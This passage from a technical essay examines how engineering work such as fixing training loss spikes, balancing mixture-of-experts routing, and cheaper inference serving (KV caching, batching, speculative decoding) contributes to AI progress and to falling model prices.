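They also don't know why the 375B model was so much worse than most of the others. They suspect that spikes continued late into training because the learning rate stayed at its peak. In the 0.9B model, whose rate fell over time, 91% of the spikes came in the first 40% of the run. But the 3.7B, 32B and 36B models also held a constant rate and needed few rollbacks. A new form of normalisation that limits extreme values doesn't explain the pattern either, because the 375B model lacked it but the 7B model had it and still needed 43 rollbacks.

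Near step 199,555 of the 375B run, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The run resumed from step 199,500 and spiked again at almost the same place. Of ten such attempts, six reached step 199,538, and five of those spiked within the next few steps. The engineers then went back to step 196,000, and the run got past the trouble spot. The spikes returned near step 200,520. The engineers resumed from step 200,500 more than forty times before they went back to step 200,000, which got the run through.

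This fits with PaLM's replays. Restarting from the same checkpoint usually reproduced the spike, while restarting from an earlier one avoided it. If the data order stayed the same, as it normally does, the batches caused trouble only when the model was in a particular state.

### Is the know-how tacit?

Developers have published a lot of their know-how about keeping a run alive. This weakens one possible explanation for why histories of AI leave it out, which is that the skill is mostly tacit, meaning that people learn it by doing and can't easily write it down. Meta released the training logs of OPT-175B, a large language model from 2022, and *COPUS* reports from them that engineers lowered the learning rate before restarting after instabilities. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes how developers let training continue for a few steps after each of two large spikes so that other researchers could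 study the spikes.

Later technical reports go into more detail. Ling's has a section called "Bitter Lessons" on common problems and the remedies its developers tried. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* traces 16 regular dips in the loss in each phase of training to how the developers sorted their data. The sorting put duplicate texts at the same position in each of 16 files, and the model could easily predict the repeated texts. The Institute of Foundation Models has released K2-Horizon's logs, code, intermediate checkpoints and monitor thresholds.

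Some of the skill is still hard to copy from a document. The monitor's thresholds are fixed loss values, so another team would have to choose its own. The software also has no rule against repeatedly resuming from the same checkpoint. The engineers left that rule out on purpose so that repeated failures would alert a person, who then decides how far to go back. Around step 199,500, that decision got the run moving again, and nobody has written a rule for making it. A monitor that tracks only the loss can also miss other problems. K2-Horizon's 3.7B model briefly lost about 28 points on a test of knowledge and reasoning without a loss spike.

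Small experiments can turn part of this craft into general knowledge, because many researchers can run them. *Small-scale proxies* reproduced two problems of giant models in small ones, and identified cases where the growth of gradients and internal values predicts an instability before it appears. Understanding why a remedy works can take years. PaLM's developers published z-loss in 2022 and it became a common safeguard, but the evidence that it works partly by limiting rounding errors came only in 2026.

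Results from small models can mislead too. *A Theory on Adam Instability* warns that a spike reproduced at small scale may have a different cause from the original and need a different remedy. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, a remedy that subtracts the average from each token's update gave the lowest loss of the six methods compared on a 162-million-parameter model, but the highest on a 404-million-parameter model at the same learning rate.

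## Making mixture-of-experts models trainable

The router in a mixture-of-experts model may learn to send nearly every token to the same few experts, so the others get little training and their parameters go to waste. This failure, called routing collapse, can't happen in dense models. Researchers proposed mixtures of experts in 1991, but developers of large language models adopted them widely only in the 2020s, and routing collapse may be one reason for the delay.

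### The router and the cost of a token

A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the single feed-forward network with many separate sub-networks, called experts. The router is a small matrix with one row per expert, and multiplying it by a token's vector gives one score per expert. In the standard design, called top-k selection, the layer runs only the k experts with the highest scores, then sums their outputs, weighted by a softmax of those scores.

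Suppose four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0.5 and −1 for a token, and k is 2. The first two run, with weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and the other two require no computation.

About 493 billion of Beam's 501 billion parameters are in its experts. Each token uses only eight of the 256 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer, or 15.4 billion expert parameters in total. Doubling the number of experts would nearly double the model's size but add only about 0.3% to the arithmetic per token, all of it from the larger router.

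The extra parameters in a mixture-of-experts model can make it better than a dense model that does a similar amount of arithmetic. In *Mixture of Wide Experts*, Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on 10 billion tokens each. The standard mixture of experts reached a loss of 2.22, compared with 2.45 for the dense model. It did 3% more arithmetic per token and had 3.5 times as many parameters.

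### From 1991 to sparse routing

Jacobs, Jordan, Nowlan and Hinton introduced mixture-of-experts models in 1991. They trained several networks alongside a gating network, which learned how much weight to give each one for a given input. The output blended the results of all the experts, so adding experts increased the computation.

*Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017), by Noam Shazeer and colleagues, made the gate sparse, so that only the selected experts ran. According to *Prediction Is All MoE Needs* (2024), this was the first sparsely gated design, and Google placed it between LSTM layers. Google brought sparse experts to very large transformers with GShard in 2020. In 2021, its Switch Transformer cut the number of experts per token to one, which reduced communication and instability. DeepSeek-V4, K2-Horizon's largest models and Beam are all mixtures of experts.

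### How a small lead becomes a collapse

An expert learns from the tokens it receives, so one that gets slightly more tokens than the others improves faster. The router then tends to send it still more.

A two-expert example shows when this loop runs away. Suppose expert A starts with 51% of the tokens and expert B with 49%. After each round of training, let the gap between their scores equal a feedback strength, a, times the difference between their shares. A softmax then turns the new scores into new shares. If a is 3, the first gap is 3 × 0.02 = 0.06, which raises A's share to 51.5%. The table gives A's share as the rounds continue:

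| Feedback strength | Start | 2 rounds | 4 rounds | 6 rounds | 8 rounds | 10 rounds | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51.0% | 52.2% | 55.0% | 61.1% | 72.3% | 85.2% | 92.9% |
| 1.5 | 51.0% | 50.6% | 50.3% | 50.2% | 50.1% | 50.1% | 50.0% |

When the shares are nearly equal, a softmax turns a score gap of g into a share difference of about g/2. Each round therefore multiplies the difference by about a/2, where a is the feedback strength, so the difference grows if a is above 2 and shrinks if a is below 2.

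Kiselev (2026), in *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router*, writes the same loop as a continuous process:

dy/dt = a × tanh(y / 2T) − γy + h

In this equation, y is the score gap, tanh(y / 2T) is the difference in shares, and γ is the rate at which scores decay. T is the softmax temperature, and a higher T makes the shares more even for a given score gap. Any outside advantage, such as data that suits one expert better, is represented by h. When h = 0, the balanced state is stable only if a is at most 2γT. Above that threshold, any small disturbance sends the router to one of two lopsided states. The example in the table uses γ = T = 1.

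A router's preference for one expert is also hard to reverse. With a feedback strength of 4, Kiselev's formula implies that the neglected expert needs an outside advantage of about 1.07 before the router switches to it. Without feedback, the same advantage would give it 74% of the tokens.

Kiselev also trained a two-expert classifier on handwritten digits. Biasing the router towards one expert lowered accuracy, and a balancing penalty largely prevented the drop. The effect appeared only with tiny experts, because a wider expert could solve the task alone. Real models route inputs to several experts out of hundreds, so this work identifies a mechanism that could cause collapse but can't be used to predict when a large run will collapse.

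An expert that the router rarely uses may recover slowly, even when using it more would improve the prediction. *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Xu, Deng and Zeng, 2026) traces this to the softmax. If an expert's probability is p, the gradient on its score is proportional to p, because an expert with little weight hardly affects the output. A change in the score then changes the probability by an amount also proportional to p. With two experts, the probability therefore grows at a rate proportional to p², and an expert that starts at 0.1% takes roughly ten times as long to recover as one that starts at 1%. With more experts, recovery can be much faster if the dominant experts are also the ones that harm the prediction most.

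Researchers tested how quickly a suppressed expert recovers in a small transformer with eight experts per layer, two active per token, and no balancing penalty. They pushed one expert's average probability down to between 0.5% and 4%, then measured how long it took to return to 5%. It took about 800 steps on average, counting any expert that had not recovered by step 1,024 as taking 1,024. They then removed part of the gradient that distinguished the suppressed expert from its main rival. This delayed recovery by 44 steps, or 59 when they also limited how many tokens each expert could take. The delay was clear but only 6–7%, so most of the recovery must have come from other parts of the training signal.

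### Keeping the load even

*Outrageously Large Neural Networks* added a penalty to the training loss that grows as the experts' loads become more unequal. The penalty takes time to work, so Shazeer and colleagues also started training with nearly equal loads to keep any expert from running out of memory. Many later models use a different formula:

balancing loss = n × Σ fᵢPᵢ

Here n is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability the router gives that expert. With two experts and an even split, the loss is 2 × (0.5² + 0.5²) = 1. With a 93–7 split it is about 1.74. Developers multiply this loss by a small weight and add it to the prediction loss. The fractions fᵢ change in jumps and provide no gradient, so training reduces the loss by lowering the router's probabilities for the busiest experts.

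A penalty for uneven use of experts can conflict with the main training objective. Suppose 80% of a batch is computer code and one of two experts is much better at code. The best routing sends that expert 80% of the tokens, but the penalty pushes some code to the expert that handles it worse. Mankash and colleagues saw this conflict on artificial data with 16 clusters and 16 experts. When they raised the penalty's weight from 0.0001 to 0.05, the share of examples that the model reproduced exactly fell from 97.4% to 94.7%. The choice of experts also became a much weaker indicator of an example's cluster.

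GShard also put a hard limit on each expert's load, which caps memory use and waiting time. The usual limit is an even share of the tokens times a capacity factor. With 1,000 tokens, eight experts, two experts per token and a factor of 1.25, each expert accepts at most 312 tokens. If the router sends an expert 400, the layer drops 88, which continue without that expert's computation. *Compass-v3* (Maria, 2025) describes a model from the e-commerce company Shopee whose developers turned off token dropping for stability.

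The Compass-v3 developers also took two precautions that many others take. They applied z-loss, the penalty that PaLM's developers used on output logits, to the router's scores. They also computed the router in FP32 instead of BF16. Maria gives overflow as the reason, but BF16 has a wide range, so coarse rounding seems at least as likely a danger. Between 16 and 32, BF16 values are 0.125 apart, so scores of 20.00 and 20.05 both round to 20.00 and the choice between those two experts becomes arbitrary.

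A method that Wang and colleagues published in 2024 balances the load without a penalty. Each expert has a bias, bᵢ, that the layer adds to its score when choosing the top k. Teng, Li and Wen (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training*, give the rule for updating it after each batch:

bᵢ ← bᵢ + u × sign(average load − load of expert i)

At each step, an overloaded expert's bias falls by u and an underloaded expert's rises by u. In Beam, the weights for combining outputs still come from the unbiased scores, so the bias affects only which experts run. This balancing adds no gradient that could conflict with the prediction loss. DeepSeek-V4 uses u = 0.001, as does Beam at the start of its run. At that rate, the gap between an overloaded expert's score and an underloaded one's closes by 0.002 per step, so undoing the 93–7 split from the example would take about 1,300 steps.

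The evidence on whether the bias is better than the penalty is mixed. Teng and colleagues tested both on a model with 10.3 billion parameters, which averaged 66.3% on seven benchmarks with the penalty and 64.3% with the bias. The penalty also scored higher on a smaller model, 54.0% to 50.8%. These runs are weak evidence about frontier training because they used at most 67 billion tokens, and the larger model used an update rate ten times that of DeepSeek-V4. Their own method, which gives more weight to experts with high losses, scored highest (67.7% on the larger model). They argue for it on the grounds that a balanced router can still send tokens to a poorly trained expert.

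### Does an even load make a better model?

Mankash and colleagues also separated balance from quality in language models. Their design differs from a standard mixture of experts because each expert writes to its own fixed part of the output. The models chose 26 of 512 experts for each token and trained on a billion tokens of scientific text:

| Training recipe | Best training loss | Experts in effective use | Busiest expert's load, relative to an even share |
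|---|---|---|---|
| Light balancing penalty and z-loss | 4.1186 | 474 | 2.7 times |
| Dense model with matched arithmetic | 4.1524 | – | – |
| Strong balancing penalty | 4.1624 | 501 | 1.8 times |
| z-loss only | 4.1626 | 28 | 19.7 times |

The runs with the most and least even load finished with almost the same loss, and both were worse than the dense model. The best result came from light balancing. Some attempts to force broad use of experts early in training did worse still. Choosing experts almost at random for the first 150 million tokens gave a loss of 5.77 after 300 million tokens, against 4.71 for the control. These are small, single runs, so the tiny differences at the bottom of the table mean little. But the difference between 501 and 28 experts in use is large enough to show that balance alone didn't determine quality here.

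Balance matters more for speed than for model quality. If each expert had its own chip, the busiest chip in the z-loss-only run would have about 20 times the average work, and the others would wait for it. Putting several experts on each chip averages out some of the imbalance, but a badly skewed router can still slow a run severely without making the model much worse. For this reason, Shazeer and colleagues tracked the load of the busiest expert.

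According to *Hierarchical Mixture-of-Experts with Two-Stage Optimization* (2026), developers increasingly aim for structured balance under practical constraints rather than equal use of every expert. Experts can also specialise while carrying equal loads. If half the tokens are code and half are prose, a router with two experts can send all the code to one and all the prose to the other.

### Instability late in training

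Beam's engineers used the per-expert bias, z-loss on the router and a small penalty on imbalance within each sequence, but found that routing could still become unstable at large scale, particularly late in training. The bias's update rule may explain this, because it responds only to the sign of the imbalance. An expert 1% over its share gets the same correction as one 500% over. The biases keep moving by 0.001 at every step even when the loads are almost even, which can change the routing when experts have similar scores.

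The engineers suspected that such constant corrections do harm once the routing has settled, so they made them shrink over the run:

update size = ½ × 0.001 × [1 + cos(π × progress)]

Progress stays at 0 until the end of the warm-up, then rises to 1 at the end of training. The update starts at 0.001 and falls to 0.0005 when progress is 0.5 and about 0.00002 when it is 0.9. The paper reports that this significantly improved stability. By the end, the busiest expert's load was only 1.04 times an even share, though the other safeguards must have contributed.

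*DeepSeek-V4* describes several changes to routing since DeepSeek-V3. The engineers replaced the function that turns scores into weights. They also removed a limit on how many servers could hold a token's experts, which required them to redesign how they spread the model over chips. In the first few layers, a fixed rule now chooses experts based on the token's identity. Those layers have no learned router, so they can't develop the feedback loop. Like Beam, DeepSeek-V4 still uses a small balancing penalty within sequences alongside the bias.

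Even so, DeepSeek-V4 had loss spikes, and rolling back didn't stop them from recurring. The engineers found that the spikes consistently came with extreme values in the mixture-of-experts layers, which the routing seemed to make worse. One remedy, Anticipatory Routing, chooses each token's experts using parameters from some steps earlier, while the experts themselves use the current parameters. It slows training by about 20%, so the software turns it on only after detecting a spike and later returns to normal training. The engineers also capped the values inside each expert at 10. They say they don't yet have a full theoretical explanation of why either remedy works.

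### Why did it take so long?

The history partly supports the view that many small fixes made an old idea practical. Between 2017 and 2026, developers added the balancing penalty, capacity limits, z-loss on the router, and the per-expert bias and its schedule. None of these changed the basic method of routing tokens to experts. *A Comprehensive Survey of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) still lists training stability and load balancing among the field's most critical challenges.

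Training problems don't seem to fully explain why mixture-of-experts models took so long to spread. The first 26 years are probably irrelevant, because a mixture that runs every expert saves no arithmetic. But by 2022, Google had published several very large sparse models, and the balancing penalty, capacity limits and router z-loss were all public. If the lack of those fixes had been the only obstacle, mixtures might have spread sooner. Closed laboratories may have used mixtures earlier without saying so, in which case the delay was shorter than it looks.

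Training Compass-v3 seems to have required both faster links between chips and better software. Its developers kept all traffic between a layer's experts inside one eight-GPU server, where NVLink is fast, but this didn't remove the bottleneck. Profiling showed that recombining the experts' results took the most time because of redundant memory copies, so the developers had to rewrite that operation too.

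Larger training budgets may also have helped. Beam routes each token to 8 of 256 experts per layer, so the average expert trains on 1/32 of the tokens, or about 740 billion. In a run of 10 billion tokens, it would train on only about 300 million. Mankash and colleagues found that their routed design had a higher loss than the dense model for the first 5.5 billion tokens and a lower loss afterwards. If large models behave similarly, mixtures become more attractive as runs get longer, even without new techniques.

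Fine-grained experts, which DeepSeek introduced in DeepSeekMoE, are a new idea rather than a small fix. They divide a layer into many small experts instead of a few large ones. Beam largely follows this design. Compass-v3 instead has 16 large experts, with four active per token, because its developers found that many small matrix multiplications used the hardware poorly. It has about 3.5 times as many parameters as it uses per token, compared with 21 times for Beam. A mixture of experts can therefore work without fine-grained experts, but the very sparse models of 2026 may depend on them.

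Separating these explanations would require large training runs that each leave out one fix, and few developers would pay for them. The fixes are also only partly systems engineering. Capacity limits, FP32 routers and faster memory operations mostly help a given method run quickly and reliably, but the balancing penalty and the bias change which experts process a token, and so change what the model computes. Mixture-of-experts models are therefore better evidence that histories can understate small technical fixes than that they understate systems engineering in particular.

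## Serving models cheaply

A developer trains a model once but pays for every answer it generates. Much of that cost comes from moving data between a chip's memory and its arithmetic circuits, and engineers have found many ways to move less. Because models now learn partly from their own answers, cheaper serving also makes training cheaper.

### Prefill and decode

A model answers a request in two phases. During prefill, it processes all the tokens of the prompt at once and produces the first token of the answer. During decode, it generates the rest one at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it.

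Decode leaves most of a chip idle. To generate one token with a 13-billion-parameter model in a 16-bit format, an A100 has to read all 26 gigabytes of weights from its main memory, which takes about 17 milliseconds at 1.5 terabytes per second. The calculations take less than 0.1 milliseconds at peak speed, so the arithmetic circuits work about 0.5% of the time. In prefill, the chip reads the weights once for the whole prompt. *DistServe* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that a single 512-token prompt could keep an A100 almost fully busy with a model of this size.

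Servers can speed up decode by generating the next token for many users at once, since they then read the weights only once for all of them. In this example, it would take about 200 users for the arithmetic to take as long as reading the weights, but the chip runs out of memory long before that.

### The KV cache

Attention needs the keys and values of all earlier tokens each time the model generates a new one. The server stores them in the KV cache because recomputing them every time would waste a lot of computation.

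Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*, work out its size for OPT-13B, a model with 40 layers and a width of 5,120. Each token needs a key and a value in every layer, at 2 bytes per number:

2 × 5,120 × 40 × 2 bytes ≈ 800 kilobytes per token

A text of 2,048 tokens, the longest the model can handle, takes up about 1.6 gigabytes of cache. On an A100 with 40 gigabytes of memory, the weights leave about 12 gigabytes for the cache, enough for seven such texts.

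Newer models have a smaller cache per token but much longer texts. Consider a model with 60 layers, each with 8 key-value heads of dimension 128, stored in BF16:

2 × 8 × 128 × 60 × 2 bytes ≈ 246 kilobytes per token

With a million tokens, the cache takes up 246 gigabytes for one user, which is more than three H100s can hold. Ordinary attention also reads the whole cache for each new token, and that alone would take four H100s reading in parallel about 18 milliseconds.

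### Sharing the chip between users

Requests arrive at different times and need answers of different lengths. If a server batches four requests whose answers take 50, 100, 150 and 500 tokens, and waits for all of them to finish, it runs 500 steps and generates only 800 of a possible 2,000 tokens. Continuous batching updates the batch after every token, so a waiting request can immediately replace a finished one. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, estimate that continuous batching avoided 54% waste when they generated training data for Olmo 3, an open family of language models.

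Earlier serving software also wasted most of the cache memory. It stored each request's keys and values in one continuous stretch and reserved enough for the longest possible answer because the length isn't known in advance. Kwon and colleagues found that only 20.4% to 38.2% of the reserved memory held real data. Their system, vLLM, adapts paging, a memory-management technique from operating systems. It divides the cache into small blocks, allocates them as the text grows, and uses an attention kernel that can read blocks scattered around memory. Several answers to the same prompt can also share the prompt's blocks. vLLM served two to four times as many requests as the best earlier systems at the same delay, without changing the model's output quality.

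Prefill and decode also interfere with each other on the same chip, because a long prompt delays other users waiting for their next token. DistServe runs the two phases on separate GPUs and sends the KV cache from one to the other. In one test with a 13-billion-parameter model, an A100 doing both jobs could handle about 1.6 requests per second within the delay limits. A GPU doing only prefill handled 5.6, and one doing only decode handled 10. Two prefill GPUs and one decode GPU can therefore handle 10 requests per second, or 3.3 per GPU, which is 2.1 times the rate of a GPU doing both jobs. *Mooncake* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that a design of this kind let the Chinese chatbot Kimi handle 75% more requests under real workloads.

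The right ratio of prefill to decode machines depends on the requests. *Reasoning Language Model Inference Serving Unveiled* (2025) tested one machine of each kind on reasoning models, which write long answers. Performance got worse because the prefill machine was mostly idle while the decode machine was overloaded.

### Guessing ahead

Speculative decoding uses the idle arithmetic in a different way. A small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all of them in a single pass, as if they were a short prompt. When memory is the limit, checking five tokens takes hardly longer than generating one. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DSpark*, give the average time per token as

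(drafting time + checking time) / tokens accepted

If drafting takes 2 milliseconds, checking takes 20, and the large model accepts three tokens per round, each token takes about 7 milliseconds instead of 20.

The acceptance rule preserves the large model's output probabilities exactly. Suppose the draft model gives tokens A and B a probability of 50% each, while the large model gives A 80% and B 20%. The server always accepts a drafted A. It accepts a drafted B with probability 0.2 / 0.5, or 40% of the time, and otherwise replaces it with A. B therefore appears 20% of the time and A 80%, the same as under the large model alone. After a rejection, the server throws away the rest of the draft.

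Cheng and colleagues, mostly at DeepSeek, built DSpark to address two weaknesses of the method. Fast draft models guess all their tokens at once, so if both "of course" and "no problem" are likely, they may propose "of problem". DSpark adds a small component that adjusts each guess to the one before it. It also estimates how likely each guess is to be accepted and checks fewer when the server is busy. Extra checks use spare capacity on a quiet server, but on a busy one they take up capacity that other users need.

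In production, DSpark generated text 60–85% faster for each user of the smaller DeepSeek-V4 model than DeepSeek's previous method did, at the same total throughput. The previous method already used speculative decoding, so the gain over plain decoding is larger. But speculative decoding and batching use the same idle circuits, so multiplying their speedups would overstate the total.

### Smaller weights and smaller caches

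Quantising the weights, which means storing them in a shorter format than the one used in training, also speeds up decode. In the 13-billion-parameter example, 4-bit weights would take 6.5 gigabytes instead of 26, so the chip could read them in about 4 milliseconds. Quantising the KV cache also helps. *Inference Optimization of Foundation Models on AI Accelerators* (2024) describes a test in which vLLM stored the cache in FP8 on an A100, a chip with no FP8 arithmetic. Throughput rose 1.49-fold, and accuracy on a coding test fell by up to 2.4%.

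Changing attention itself saves more memory. In the original transformer, every head has its own keys and values, so a model of width 8,192, with 64 heads of dimension 128 and 60 layers, would need a cache of about 2 terabytes for a million tokens. Multi-query attention, which Noam Shazeer proposed in 2019, lets all the heads share one set of keys and values, but makes the model somewhat worse. Grouped-query attention is a compromise in which several heads share a set, as in the 246-gigabyte example. Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced, stores one short vector per token and derives the keys and values from it. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes describes this sequence as recovering most of the quality that multi-query attention lost, while keeping the cache small.

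The models in *DeepSeek-V4* also compress the cache along the length of the text. Some layers use learned weights to merge the entries of every few neighbouring tokens into one, and the attention indexer then selects among the merged entries. Other layers merge many more tokens into each entry and attend to all the merged entries. Every layer also keeps the most recent tokens uncompressed, since nearby words usually matter most. DeepSeek says the resulting cache is about 2% of the size of one with 8 key-value heads of dimension 128 in BF16. That would shrink the cache in the 246-gigabyte example to about 5 gigabytes.

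*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* shrinks the cache further by letting some layers reuse the cache entries of earlier layers and storing the entries in FP4. The part of the cache that grows with the text takes 890 bytes per token, 437 times less than in DeepSeek's first model, so a million tokens fit in 0.9 gigabytes. The new model performs better overall than DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose cache is four times as large. The compression may still reduce performance, because the new model also has about twice as many parameters and was trained on 40% more tokens.

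These savings matter most for agents, which reprocess their whole history with each tool result. A server can save the cache between calls instead of repeating the prefill, but this requires storing a lot of data and moving it quickly. DeepSeek therefore cut its on-disk cache to about an eighth of its previous size, partly by recomputing the entries for the most recent tokens when the next request arrives.

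Paging and continuous batching are purely systems engineering, and speculative decoding nearly is, although it needs a second model. Compressed attention isn't purely systems engineering, because it changes what the model computes.

### Serving inside training

Between 2018 and 2023, developers improved models mainly by scaling up pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* says that OpenAI scaled up pretraining a million-fold from GPT-1 to GPT-4. Developers have since put much more effort into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* attributes 18 months of OpenAI's gains, from o1 to the GPT-5 series, to reinforcement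 learning and other work done after pretraining on the same base model.

Reinforcement learning includes a large serving job because the model has to generate the text of each attempt, or rollout. Each update changes the model, so old rollouts soon go out of date and it has to generate new ones. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that memory bandwidth is the main limit on generation speed, as in ordinary serving, and that one round of rollouts for a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model typically takes 15 to 20 minutes.

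*Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) collects earlier measurements in which rollouts took roughly 70%, 85% and over 90% of the time per training step. In the paper's own tests, the share was 49% with shorter answers and 58% with long reasoning. If rollouts take 85% of the time, doubling their speed makes each step 1.7 times as fast. If they take 49%, it makes each step only 1.3 times as fast.

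The share of a whole training budget used to generate rollouts varies much more. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3, Morrison and colleagues attribute 87% of the energy used in its own post-training to generating rollouts, which averaged over 10,000 tokens. The GPUs that updated the model sat idle about 75% of the time, waiting for rollouts. But pretraining and the other shared stages used far more energy, so rollouts made up only about 5% of the final model's total.

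Beam had a much larger reinforcement learning stage, which used about 10,500 GPUs for four weeks and generated over 100 million rollouts. Pretraining used 6,144 GPUs for 21.9 days. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives 3.9 to 5.4 inference GPUs for every training GPU in the reinforcement learning stage, so 80–84% of the GPUs were generating text. If all of them ran throughout, rollouts took roughly 55% of the GPU time in the two stages combined. The report also says that Beam's abilities kept improving with more reinforcement learning, with no sign of a plateau. For a model like this, a faster decode kernel saves more training time than an equal speedup in pretraining.

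Generating text also uses chips less fully than pretraining does. To estimate costs, Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes 5–20% utilisation for reinforcement learning and 15–35% for pretraining. If these assumptions are right, engineers probably have more room to raise utilisation in reinforcement learning than in pretraining.

Ordinary serving techniques need some adaptation for training, because a training step often has to wait for its slowest rollout, whereas a chatbot's server is designed to keep each user's wait short. *Beat the long tail* (2025) adapted speculative decoding for training and cut generation time by up to 50%, with no loss of accuracy in training. Developers can also keep updating the model while slow rollouts finish, but then it learns from text that an older version generated. If the serving and training software round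 numbers differently, they assign different probabilities to the same token, which distorts the updates.

Speeding up rollouts doesn't guarantee faster learning. Of the 80 methods that Gholipour and colleagues compared, only 12 were reported to both generate rollouts more efficiently and need fewer of them.

### Falling prices

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly the price of a given level of ability falls. They multiplied token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 by the number of tokens each model used on three benchmarks, then estimated how this cost changed over time for models with the same score. They focused on models that beat every earlier one on either score or price, since a buyer who cares only about score and price would choose one of these.

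For this group, prices fell roughly five- to tenfold a year. To separate technical progress from shrinking profit margins, the researchers looked at open-weight models, which any company can serve, so competition should keep prices close to cost. They then corrected for hardware, using an estimate that the cost of a given amount of computing falls 30% a year. That means multiplying the price reduction by 0.7, which leaves about 3. The table gives the yearly reduction on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and AIME, a mathematics competition, with 90% confidence intervals in brackets:

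| Models | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Best value, all | 5.3 (2.4–11.5) | 11.7 (5.3–25.9) |
| Best value, open-weight | 4.6 (2.2–9.6) | 4.7 (1.9–11.3) |
| Best value, open-weight, corrected for hardware | 3.2 (1.5–6.8) | 3.3 (1.4–7.9) |
| All open-weight, corrected for hardware | 0.85 (0.4–1.7) | 1.9 (1.0–3.6) |

The 3× figure depends heavily on the choice of models. Across all open-weight models, the corrected price on GPQA Diamond didn't clearly fall. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that developers design many models for other goals, such as speed. That is plausible, but it means the figure applies only to the models that offer the best value.

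The hardware correction may also be too small, so some of what remains after it could still be hardware progress. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* puts the cost of serving the same model at the same speed at $0.59 per million tokens on an H100 and $0.082 on NVIDIA's newer GB200 system. At 30% a year, hardware improvements would take more than five years to produce that difference. Part of the difference comes from software written for the new system, and it affects the 3× only if companies were already using that hardware by November 2025.

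Gundlach and colleagues interpret the 3× as a fall in the number of operations needed for a task. But they measured prices, and paging or better batching lowers the price of a token without removing any operations, so their data can't separate these gains from those due to better models.

Meanwhile, the cost of running the best available model rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because these models have become larger and reason for longer. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that a new ability may not stay expensive for long, since the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls quickly.

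### Does distillation explain the fall?

Byrnes accepts the 3× figure but attributes most of it to distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. As the largest models improve, the small ones trained on them reach scores that used to require a bigger model. Gundlach and colleagues explicitly include distillation in their definition of algorithmic progress, so the disagreement is about the cause of the trend rather than its size.

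Distillation also means that some of the savings per answer come from extra training. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that developers can cut the compute per answer about tenfold by using 10 to 100 times more compute for training. Neither the hardware correction nor the focus on open-weight models removes this effect from the 3×.

A commenter on Byrnes's post objected that distillation can't sustain a trend because it is a one-time invention. The commenter argued that it made small models much better when developers first used it, but that since then small models should have improved only as fast as the large ones they learn from. Byrnes replied that distilling Claude Opus 4.5 into a 50-billion-parameter model should give a better result than distilling the older Opus 3.5 into one of the same size. A 40-billion-parameter model distilled from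 Opus 4.5 might then match a 100-billion-parameter model distilled from Opus 3.5, and it would cost less to run. The commenter accepted this for models of a fixed size.

Byrnes's reply explains how a one-time invention can keep lowering prices, but this works only while the large models keep improving. They improve partly because developers use more compute to train them, so multiplying the 3× by the growth in training compute would probably count some of that growth twice, as in Byrnes's utilisation example. Neither side offered measurements. One could test this directly by distilling successive frontier models into small models of the same size and comparing the small models' scores.

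## How much of measured progress is engineering

Price data can't separate better algorithms from better engineering. Most studies of training count operations instead, which separates the two only by leaving out most of the engineering.

### What the usual measure counts

The usual measure is the compute-efficiency gain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a function of the size of the run. If an old method reaches a given loss with C operations and a new one reaches it with C / f(C), the gain is f(C).

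The definition of the gain ignores how long each operation takes. An engineer who raises utilisation from 30% to 60% halves the cost of a run, but the gain is still 1, which means no improvement. Moving the arithmetic from BF16 to FP8 also leaves it at 1, provided the model learns equally well. In Dao and colleagues' test on GPT-2 medium, FlashAttention made attention 5.7 times faster but used 13% more operations, so by this measure it was a slight loss.

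Engineering can still affect estimates of compute efficiency indirectly. FlashAttention made it practical to train on longer texts, which lowered the loss of GPT-2 small. A study that compares models by their parameters and tokens would attribute this improvement to a better algorithm. Apart from such indirect effects, these estimates can't show whether engineering's contribution is large.

### The 22,000-fold estimate

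Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected test results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted a formula in which the loss depends on two quantities:

loss ≈ A / (effective parameters)^α + B / (effective data)^β

Effective parameters and data are the real quantities multiplied by factors that grow exponentially with publication year. The fitted factors grow faster if newer models beat older ones with the same parameters and data. The paper then calculates training operations as 6 × parameters × tokens, so a model trained at 20% utilisation would look identical in the dataset to the same model trained at 60%. The method also can't measure the speedup from FlashAttention, which the paper's introduction lists among the field's innovations.

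"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" (Ho et al.) found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months. The 95% confidence interval was 4.5 to 14.3 months, and the conference version gives a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. Extended from 2014 to 2023, the trend implies a roughly 22,000-fold reduction in the compute needed. Physical compute grew roughly a million-fold over the same period.

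Ho and colleagues call the extrapolation naive and point out that their data contain no gain of even 10,000. Their method also can't identify which inventions produced the gain.

### Two changes that grow with scale

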